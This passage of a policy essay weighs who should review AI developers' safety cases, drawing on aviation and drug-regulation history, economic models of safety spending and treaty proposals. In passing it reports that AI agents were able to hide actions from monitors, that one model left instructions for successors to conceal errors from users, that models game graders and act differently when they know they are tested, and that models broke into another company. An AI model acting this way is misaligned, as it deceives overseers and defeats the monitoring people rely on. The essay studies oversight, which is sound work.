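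OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By the end of the month it was reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

FINRA gets its power from federal law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can overturn its decisions. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end the firm's business. An AI company that left a voluntary body would lose little more than a seal of approval. Hassabis expects companies to want that seal, because being tested would show that they matter.

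Industry funding does not necessarily compromise a reviewer's judgment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates, but those companies cannot stop paying or choose a more lenient regulator. An AI developer, by contrast, can let an evaluator's contract expire.

Hassabis's proposal covers the release of models but not their training. A body like the one he proposes could review a safety case for a finished model, but another reviewer would have to decide whether the training run could go ahead.

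### A government agency

Amodei prefers a federal agency like the FAA with legal power to block unsafe models. In June he asked for mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such an agency could demand any evidence the law allowed, and a developer that refused would face penalties.

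Courts could overrule the agency, and so could the president if the agency answered to him. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues against a regulator controlled by the White House and for independent standard-setting and auditing. According to TechCentral, an episode earlier that summer involving Anthropic's model Fable 5 showed that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight.

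In November Amodei asked that the government follow a defined administrative process when it uses its power. Such a process could require the agency to give its reasons in writing, allow the company to answer them by a set date, and let it appeal. A default-halt rule needs a process like this too. If an agency rejects a safety case without identifying the claim that failed, the developer does not know what to fix, and the undisclosed reason might be political.

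Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would set the standard, and licensed private verifiers would monitor developers continuously and report at least twice a year to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the bill, explains that the government cannot run the tests itself because they do not exist yet.

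| Reviewer | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Everything the company knows | Any step | The company's board; outsiders only if a law allows it |
| Embedded evaluators | What their contract allows | Nothing | The company, by ignoring them or ending the contract |
| Standards body, in Hassabis's proposal | Models that developers submit before release | Nothing at first; later, release in the United States | Developers, by leaving, until the law requires them to take part |
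| Government agency, in Amodei's proposal | What the law makes developers hand over | Release, training and internal use | Courts, and perhaps the president |

A government agency that sees little of what happens inside a company could rely on evaluators embedded there, and the evaluators could use the agency's power to stop a training run. This would work only if the evaluators could send the agency their full findings, including anything the developer redacted from the public version.

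### How everyone accepted a bad safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a hot pipe. The danger had already been in the design for decades when the manufacturer, BAE Systems, helped to produce a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005.

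Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how much work remained.

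The Ministry's independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without having read BAE's reports. The Ministry's project team, which had the final say, had left the job to a fairly junior person with too little supervision. So the safety case had an author, an independent reviewer and an official to accept it, but none of them checked whether the aircraft was safe.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format of safety cases is part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that it invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so. She would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe.

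Defenders of safety cases can answer that the Nimrod team ignored good practice, which already required them to deal with objections. One badly made case does not show that well-made ones are useless. But the assumption behind the Nimrod case could easily recur in AI. A developer that has completed ten training runs without serious harm may start to treat the safety case for the eleventh as a formality, even though the eleventh model can do things the others could not.

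### Remedies and the evidence for them

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short enough to be useful. Clymer and colleagues go further and want a separate case against the system. Psychological experiments give some support for this. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people with strong opinions on the death penalty to judge research about it. Telling them to be fair made little difference to their bias, but it fell much more when they were asked whether they would have judged the same study as highly if its results had been the opposite. The participants were students with nothing at stake, so the effect might be weaker on engineers whose bonuses depend on a training run.

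People who write the case against their own project may also do it badly on purpose, so someone else usually writes it, as at OpenAI. But in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups thought better when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone played the part. OpenAI could make its dissenting reports more useful by asking for volunteers who doubt that the run is safe.

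Some direct evidence from AI supports independent challenge. After three weeks of work by two people, METR and Redwood found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. QinetiQ was also formally independent, but METR and Redwood actually read the code.

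The 1986 Challenger accident shows why a company should record dissent and pass it on. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the space shuttle's boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but their managers overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know that the engineers still objected. A written dissent that had to reach those officials might have stopped the launch, although they could also have read it and launched anyway.

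People will write down an objection only if they think it is safe. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, evaluators will hear less from employees who fear being fired for talking to them.

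### Reviewers who need the developer's help

A nuclear regulator can hire engineers who have spent their careers on reactors like the one under review. Someone reviewing a frontier AI model often has to learn about it from its developers, using their software, because no one else has worked with it.

Three outside researchers investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

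More staff would help, but not enough. Suppose that a model attempts 200 million tasks in a run, and that six evaluators each read 100 task records a day for 80 working days, or 48,000 in total. If they chose the records at random and found no attempt at sabotage, they could be 95% confident only that the run contained fewer than about 12,500 such attempts, or 1 in 16,000 tasks.

Reviewers therefore have to search with AI, and they need to know how much the search misses. They could measure this by planting examples of sabotage, as the developer did to test its monitors in the earlier safety case. The reviewers should write the examples themselves, because the developer's staff would tend to write the kinds of sabotage that their own monitors already catch. It would also be unwise to rely only on the developer's own models for the search, because they may be poor inspectors of their successors.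 According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

The developer's tests also need checking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

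### Models that notice the test

A reviewer can run its own tests with its own staff and still get a misleading result if the model recognises the tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated or overseen. That joint work also found that, as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what a grader seemed to want over what users had asked for.

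A reviewer can compare how a model behaves in tests and in ordinary use. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 1 of 10,000 test tasks, but in 1 of 500 similar tasks that employees give it in their daily work. The tests then understate the problem by a factor of 20, and the reviewer should base its estimate on the daily work. The comparison fails if the model acts as though it is always being watched, or if monitors miss most of what it does in daily use.

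Only a reviewer with access to internal records can make this comparison. A standards body or agency that received a finished model 30 days before release would have to rely on tests. This is a strong reason for embedded evaluators, even if someone else makes the decision. During training, though, a model mostly attempts tasks that a grader scores, so there is little ordinary use to compare.

### When experts disagree

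Two experts can read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions. The reviewer should first ask each expert which claim in the case the other has misjudged, and what they would expect to see if their own conclusion were right.

Suppose the case's author thinks that the monitors catch 95% of a model's cheating, but a critic thinks that they catch only 60% of the cheating that a model learns by itself. The developer could test this on a small model that has learned to cheat from faulty tasks. If the model cheats 20 times and the monitors catch 19 of them, that result is about 770 times as likely if the catch rate is 95% as if it is 60%, so the reviewer can side with the author about the small model. The critic might still doubt that a larger model would be as easy to catch.

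Some disagreements have no such test. For example, nobody can check today whether a much more capable model would keep its present aims. If a critic raises a specific objection that the developer cannot answer, the evidence is inconclusive and the reviewer should not allow the run, even if most of the experts are satisfied. But a vague worry should not be enough to block a run, because a competitor could always find an expert who has one. An objector should have to explain how the harm could happen and which safeguard would fail to prevent it.

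The developer can also change the project so that the disagreement matters less. If the critic believes the model will become dangerous at between two and four times its present amount of reinforcement learning, and the author thinks eight times would be safe, both can accept a run that stops at one and a half times. The developer gets part of the run, and the tests at the end of it might show who was closer to the truth.

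## What the rule does to developers' spending on safety

A reviewer who cannot settle a disagreement between experts will often want another test, which usually only the developer can run. Whether the developer will pay for it depends partly on what happens to its project if the test isn't run.

### What each default rewards

Suppose an AI model is worth $2 billion to its developer if work continues, and a $10 million test has a 4% chance of uncovering a danger that would stop the work. Under a danger trigger, work continues if nobody runs the test, so running it costs the developer $10 million and, on average, another $80 million in lost value. A developer that cares only about money would therefore run the test only if the undetected danger would later cost it more than $2.25 billion in damages and lost customers.

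Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found a similar effect in an economic model of ordinary products. A duty to disclose risks can lead companies to learn less about them, because they can no longer keep bad results to themselves. Under a danger trigger, bad results stop the project as well as embarrassing the company, so a legislature that chooses this kind of rule also has to require the tests.

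Under a default-halt rule, the developer gains nothing by skipping the test, because an untested model stays halted. The 4% chance of a bad result therefore no longer deters the developer from testing. Raman and colleagues recommend affirmative safety partly because it gives developers an incentive to comply with limits on risk.

But the developer benefits from any evidence the reviewer accepts, accurate or not, so it would rather run a mild test than a harsh one. Medicine shows how much selective reporting can distort the evidence. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the results printed in journals with those on file at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive. The FDA had more complete records because companies must register trials with it before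 running them if they want to use the results to support approval. An AI reviewer would need a similar rule requiring developers to declare each test in advance and then submit the result.

Even then, developers might avoid tests that the reviewer had not asked for. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that halting development unless companies make a safety case discourages them from giving models tasks in which the models might misbehave, such as hacking tests. It also discourages them from releasing models to outsiders, who might find problems. Under a default-halt rule, as under a danger trigger, a developer benefits from not knowing what an optional test would show. A reviewer can remove this incentive for the hacking test by requiring it, but cannot require a test that nobody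 has thought of yet.

Developers will also spend money on whatever the safety case has to cover. If it covers only the harm a model would do once deployed, it leaves out the chance that a foreign government will steal the training methods. Westover considers this a serious gap, because thieves could use the methods to build a dangerous model even if the company never deployed one.

### How much a developer would spend

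A simple calculation shows how the difficulty of a standard affects spending. Let *s* be what the developer spends on safety for one project, and let *k* be an amount of money that represents how hard the standard is to meet. Suppose that the chance of passing the gate is

**1 − e^(−*s*/*k*)**

where e is about 2.718. A developer that spends *k* has a 63% chance of passing, and one that spends twice as much has an 86% chance. Each extra dollar helps less than the last, and no amount makes success certain. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured *k* for any AI standard.

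If passing is worth *V* to the developer, its expected profit is *V* times the chance of passing, minus *s*. It should keep spending until one more dollar raises the expected value of the project by only a dollar. With some calculus, this gives

**best spending = *k* × ln(*V*/*k*), if *V* is greater than *k***

where ln is the natural logarithm. At that level of spending, the chance of passing is 1 − *k*/*V*. If *V* is no greater than *k*, even the first dollar adds less than a dollar of expected value, so the developer should spend nothing. The table assumes that passing is worth $2 billion.

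| Difficulty of the standard (*k*) | Best spending on safety | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | $0.30 billion | 95% |
| $0.5 billion | $0.69 billion | 75% |
| $0.74 billion | $0.74 billion | 63% |
| $1 billion | $0.69 billion | 50% |
| $1.5 billion | $0.43 billion | 25% |
| $3 billion | Nothing | 0% |

Spending on safety rises as the standard gets harder, peaks when *k* is about 37% of *V*, and then falls to zero. A standard that is too high can therefore lead developers to stop spending on safety. They also spend little when the standard is too low, because they pass easily, and a company that judges its own safety case will be tempted to set a low standard.

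Zero spending on safety can be an acceptable result. If the developer drops the project, nobody builds the dangerous model, which is the purpose of a default-halt rule, but society loses any benefits from the model and the safety research the project would have funded. The outcome is much worse if the developer continues somewhere the rule does not apply.

The formula assumes that more money always helps. Westover doubts this, because nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A developer that thought there was only a 50% chance that any argument would satisfy the reviewer should treat the $2 billion prize as worth $1 billion. With *k* at $0.5 billion, it would spend $0.35 billion instead of $0.69 billion. If it put the chance at 20%, the prize would be worth $0.4 billion and the developer would give up.

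A government can make safety cases cheaper without accepting weaker ones by funding research on how to test models or publishing examples of cases that reviewers have accepted. If this lowered *k* from $3 billion to $1 billion, the developer in the table would spend $0.69 billion on safety instead of nothing. Companies are unlikely to do enough research on testing themselves, because a method for detecting deception also helps every competitor that reads about it.

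### What happened after the 1962 drug law

The closest historical test comes from American drug regulation. From 1938, companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but their application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs also worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling them.

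*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, estimates the effects of the 1962 drug law. Companies introduced more than 40 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used trends from before the law to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without it, and he attributed most of the drop to the law. He found little evidence that the drugs kept off the market were worse than the ones that reached it. He estimated that the law cost patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

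McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) objected that Peltzman judged a drug's quality by doctors' demand for it, although Congress had acted partly because doctors could not tell which drugs worked. Another objection is that the number of new drugs had begun to fall a few years before 1962, perhaps because researchers had already made the easier discoveries. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA officials were already asking about effectiveness in the 1950s, so 1962 was not as clean a break as Peltzman's comparison requires.

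*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) partly separated the effect of drug regulation from that of a shortage of easy discoveries by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If British companies faced the same shortage, the American rules roughly doubled the cost of bringing a drug to market, a smaller effect than the American figures alone would suggest.

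So the law made companies pay for evidence. Controlled trials, which compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't, became a routine part of drug development. But companies also developed fewer drugs. The formula predicts both results, because a stricter standard raises spending on projects with a lot to gain and ends those worth less than *k*.

Drugs for rare diseases suggest that the second effect was real. Few patients would buy them, so they were worth little to a company, and the trials were expensive. Fewer than ten reached the American market in the decade before 1983. That year Congress kept the requirement to prove that the drugs worked, but gave their makers tax credits for trials, which lowered *k*, and seven years without competition, which raised *V*. More than 200 reached the market over roughly the next two decades. Some of the increase may have come from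 companies defining diseases more narrowly to qualify, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

The largest frontier AI developers have so much to gain that even a costly standard may be worth meeting. A university or a small company might face the same cost for a fraction of the reward, so a rule that covered them too could leave AI development to the few richest companies. The bigger difference from drug regulation is that a drug company in 1963 knew what a successful trial would look like, whereas an AI developer does not know what would prove that its model is not deceiving it.

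### Evidence as persuasion

In *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), the economists Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani describe a company that pays to gather evidence bit by bit, hoping to persuade a regulator to approve a product. The company wants approval even if the product is bad, but the regulator wants to approve only good products. Each result raises or lowers their shared estimate of the product's quality. The company stops its research when the estimate is high enough for approval, or so low that further research no longer seems worth the money.

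Once a purely commercial developer's safety case meets the standard, the developer has no reason to run another test, even if the result would be useful to everyone else. If its monitors have caught the required 90 of 100 planted examples, it will not willingly plant another 100. The standard therefore sets the maximum evidence such a developer will produce, as well as the minimum.

Henry and Ottaviani found that when research is costly enough, society does better if the company makes the decision itself. An opponent of default-halt rules could use this result, since evidence about frontier models is very costly. But the result depends on adding up the gains and losses of the company and the regulator. In a drug approval, the regulator can count the harm a mistake does to patients. If a mistaken approval could kill a billion people, letting the company decide would be better only if research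 were enormously costly. The result is a stronger argument against applying the rules to small projects, where a mistake would do limited harm and a full safety case might cost more than the project is worth.

Their analysis also compares regulators that can commit to a standard in advance with regulators that cannot. With AI, a reviewer might ask for more each time the developer meets its last request. A company that expected *k* to rise in this way as it spent might never start. The reviewer may have a good reason to ask for more, because what counts as convincing evidence changes as researchers learn. But it could at least promise to judge each case by the standard in force when the developer began it, unless someone has since discovered a new danger.

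### What OpenAI and Anthropic moved in 2026

Newer evidence comes from the AI companies' own gates, though it rests on the companies' own accounts. Mynavi News reported that over several months Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that work on reinforcement learning, pretraining and running finished models. It was moving more than 100 others. The company also began to require that its most sensitive training and use of models take place on computing clusters that few people can access. It was reviewing its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments, and replacing outside software with its own where it could.

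OpenAI's largest reported shift was in security. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said that OpenAI had put a quarter of its production engineering projects on hold for a concentrated push on security, and had reassigned engineers to protect its systems with help from AI models. OpenAI wrote that its September stop came "at a real competitive cost".

As the calculation predicts, both companies moved staff to safety while holding back some of their own work until they were satisfied it was safe. But other causes are at least as plausible. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, and California was preparing to sue. Anthropic's delay is a slightly better test because no incident prompted it, but Anthropic set the standard and will judge whether it has met it. Neither company has said what share of its staff or computing power now goes to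 safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether 100 people is a large move.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In February 2026, ten current and former employees said OpenAI had shifted resources from experimental research to improving ChatGPT, under pressure from Google and Anthropic (The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026)). OpenAI often refused requests for computing power from researchers outside the main language-model teams. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If the report was right, the company broke up the team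 in July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face and weeks before it moved engineers into security.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the software blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its pretraining run or will see the new one. Anthropic's October prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to its business. The blogger thinks the company did delay something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

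Slowing down does not seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a six-week delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, but it still makes it harder to argue that a delay of that length is ruinous.

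Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory is another explanation for why a company would spend money on safety without a rule requiring it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this dynamic but notes that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead the other companies about what matters. Recruits also reward safety work that they can see and admire, so a dull but important security measure might attract nobody.

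### When rivals are not bound

The value of passing the gate depends on what competitors do while the developer waits, but the calculation so far has treated it as fixed. The next table keeps *k* at $0.5 billion and changes only who has to obey the rule.

| Situation | Value of passing | Best spending on safety | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rival faces the same gate | $2 billion | $0.69 billion | 75% |
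| Every rival faces it, and some fail | $3 billion | $0.90 billion | 83% |
| An unbound rival takes many of the customers first | $0.8 billion | $0.24 billion | 38% |
| An unbound rival takes nearly all of them | $0.4 billion | Nothing | 0% |

Even when the standard and the cost of meeting it stay the same, the developer's safety spending ranges from $0.90 billion to nothing. If the rule covers the whole field, a good safety case can be a competitive advantage, because a company that passes can sell to customers that rivals who failed cannot serve. If the rule covers only one company, safety work puts that company at a competitive disadvantage.

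*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, explains that no company wants to slow down first because each week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. It gives GPT-6 Astra as an example. The model could tell that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it. Under a default-halt rule for release, that finding would have blocked the release.

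Under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so include first confirming that the level of risk in the world has changed and publicly admitting that it is relaxing its rules. Even with these conditions, a clause like this means the least careful company can lead the others to loosen their rules. A legal default-halt rule would remove this option for every company it covers, but not for those outside it.

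A developer could also move to a country without a gate. In the first line of the table, the company's expected profit is about $0.81 billion, after its safety spending and the chance of failing. If it could earn the full $2 billion elsewhere, it would leave as long as moving cost less than about $1.19 billion. With *k* at $1 billion, that limit rises to $1.69 billion. Moving thousands of staff and a data centre is expensive and slow, so most American companies would probably stay, but a new company might choose to start elsewhere.

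Governments have dealt with this in medicine by regulating sales. A Swiss drug company has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell to Americans, wherever it ran its trials. An AI law could likewise bar from the American market any model trained without an accepted safety case. That would restore most of the incentive to spend on safety for companies that want American customers, but it would not affect a government that wanted the model for its own army.

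### The argument about authoritarian states

Amodei objects to stopping AI development partly because some governments may not stop it. American companies, he wrote in November, are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a halt lasts longer than that lead, a country that does not halt will build the dangerous model first, with whatever safeguards it chooses. Westover thinks companies should slow down at once, but he shares part of this worry. One of his minor objections to safety cases is that a halt that ended only when someone wrote a convincing case might last too long.

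Whether the worry is decisive depends on how quickly halts use up the lead. If a country had a nine-month lead and a rule stopped its development for six weeks at each of four gates a year, the lead would run out in about 20 months, assuming the rival kept its pace. That is enough time for a great deal of safety research, but an unlimited halt would use up the lead.

The lead over China could also allow for longer delays because developers keep learning while a training run is paused. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. His forecasting model probably understates the setback slightly. If it is roughly right, the delay uses up about 1% of the lead, rather than the 12% to 23% that a full six-week setback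 would. It also gives very little extra time to prepare for dangerous models, although Anthropic can still use the six weeks to improve the next one.

The other is that slowing the leader also slows the companies that learn from it. Chinese companies learn partly from American ones, by training their own systems on the outputs of American models (distillation) or by stealing research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a domestic slowdown would leave them with less to copy. If halting slowed the rival half as much as the leader, the nine-month lead would last 40 months instead of 20. Nobody knows how much of the slowdown would carry over to the rival. The fraction is probably higher for a company that mostly imitates than for one with strong research of its own, and it could fall quickly if China increased its own spending in response.

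Mowshowitz thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the government has other ways to hold China back. Both men support three bills, including the Chip Security Act. Amodei's position is less simple than the phrase "infeasible and undesirable" implies. In his September essay he asked the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports, and in November he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. He accepts a six-week delay and wants a legal waiting period of months, so he evidently believes the lead is large enough to allow some caution.

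Amodei's argument therefore counts mainly against halts with no time limit, such as those under a default-halt rule. Someone who accepts his premise could support the rule but want it to include an exception, such as a review by the president if a foreign rival was about to take the lead. The exception would need careful drafting, since a developer with a weak safety case would always have a reason to claim that a rival was about to do so.

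Lifland starts from the same short lead but concludes that only an agreement with China would be enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead would last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince the Chinese government that the United States was serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. He and Amodei disagree largely about how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe. If that took one or two years, a national rule might provide enough time.

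### OpenAI's argument for shared standards

The companies' nearest rivals are each other. In its November essay, OpenAI argues that shared safety standards are needed so that progress does not put more careful developers at a disadvantage. It also says that it often has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. A company in that position may assume that its rivals are cutting corners and do the same, even if they are all being careful.

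OpenAI published its perplexity measurements, which track how well its models predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Rivals can learn from the measurements how capable OpenAI's models are, but not how much the company spends on making them safe, which is the information that would reassure a careful competitor.

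Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for a law, or for an exemption from competition law, before starting this work (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). He may be right about sharing test methods, but an agreement among competitors to delay their next models would be harder to defend because it could look like a cartel restricting supply. A government standard avoids this problem because companies can all obey the same law without making an agreement with each other.

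A voluntary standard also has to attract the least willing company. If that company will accept only a standard it already meets, the others can adopt that standard and spend no more than before, or go ahead without that company and leave it unbound. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* mentions a Washington Post finding that OpenAI and Anthropic went on releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. Neither had promised to stop releases altogether, so this was not exactly hypocrisy, but it would give a rival little reason to hold back first.

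A standard that all the leading developers kept would still cover only those developers. OpenAI expects models from around the world to approach today's frontier and become widely available. A developer that trains a model a year after the leaders, with cheaper computing power and published methods, would not have to show that the model is safe unless the law or the standard also covered that developer. For that reason, Altman said international coordination is where companies most clearly need governments.

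### A conditional treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a treaty that would cover developers in every country that signed it. Only development above a certain amount of training computation would require audits of the model, the company's information security and how the company makes decisions. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

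They give three reasons for acting internationally. Checking compliance will probably require cooperation because the supply chain for AI chips is spread across countries. Harms from AI cross borders. Competition between states could also lead each to neglect safety, repeating between countries the fall in *V* shown in the earlier table.

This treaty would let an institute pause work "if risks are unacceptable". That seems to require evidence of danger first, so an inconclusive audit would let the developer continue. The treaty would halt development by default if it instead counted a risk as unacceptable until the audit had shown otherwise. The paper describes both positions in the wider debate. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, and recommends tests convincing enough to do so, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make biological weapons.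 Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on developers. The difference matters for spending because, under Righetti's approach, governments would probably have to fund the trial themselves, as no developer would profit from the result.

The same paper reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. An auditor under the treaty would therefore often face inconclusive evidence. If the treaty did not say what happens then, each country's institute would decide the most common case, and countries that wanted to help their own companies would tend to let them proceed.

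The choice of threshold also affects which developers would spend anything on safety. Earlier proposals for international agreements set it between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, and the top of that range is a tenth of the computation in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a frontier model. A threshold of 10^21 would cover many projects that are worth less than the cost of an audit, and those projects would end. A higher threshold would spare them but would miss a growing number of dangerous models as better algorithms reduced the computation needed for the same ability. Most proposals therefore expect regular reviews. One has member states meeting at least once a year, while two specialists suggest adjusting the threshold as often as every couple of months.

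Politics is the harder obstacle. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". In July the AI Futures Project had proposed that the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years, with measures against cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* found the plan thoughtful but compared its portrayal of world leaders to a fairy tale. The two countries have agreed to the incident hotline, but it doesn't oblige either of them to stop anything.

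A treaty could begin without every country if its members penalised countries that stayed outside. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a new international organisation should certify which countries regulate AI to an agreed standard. Members would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling them specialised chips. A developer that moved to an uncertified country to avoid a gate would have to give up much of the $2 billion it was trying to protect. The threat would work on a small country hoping to attract AI companies, but much less well on China, which has a huge domestic market and is building its own chips.

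## Models already in use and models anyone can download

When a default-halt law or treaty takes effect, people will already depend on many AI models that no reviewer has accepted. Lawmakers could exempt those models (lawyers call this grandfathering), let them stay in use until a deadline for each developer to submit a safety case, or order them all out of use until a reviewer clears each one.

### Exempt, set a deadline or withdraw

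The best argument for exempting models already in use is that their use has produced evidence about safety that no new model has. Suppose that a model has held 300 million conversations and none has led to serious harm. By the formula used earlier for tests without failures, its developer can be 95% confident that the rate of serious harm is below 1 in 100 million conversations. But this evidence covers only the ways people have used the model so far, and only harms that somebody would have noticed.

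A rule that exempts old models but delays new ones also keeps the old ones in use for longer, so their faults matter more than they would have without the rule. Suppose that an exempt model deceives its users in 1% of tasks and its successor would do so in 0.5%. If the developer needs a year to write an acceptable safety case for the successor, users spend that year with the worse model.

Withdrawal avoids this by holding every model to the same standard, and it gives developers a strong reason to write their safety cases quickly. It would also immediately disrupt everyone who has built something on a withdrawn model, including hospitals and companies that had no part in making it. Developers would all submit their cases at the same time. If 60 models were in use and the reviewer could examine 20 cases a year, the last model would return after three years, and the average one after about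 a year and a half.

If the rules set a deadline, people can keep using a model while its developer gathers the evidence. How well this works depends on what happens to the model if the deadline passes without a decision. Governments have faced the same choice with chemicals and medicines.

### Two laws on existing chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over industrial chemicals. About 62,000 were already on the market when the agency began reviewing new ones, and Congress let them stay there without requiring safety data from companies. The EPA could demand data only after showing that a chemical posed certain risks, which is hard to do without data. *Chemical Regulation*, a summary by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists this among the main reasons the law achieved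 so little.

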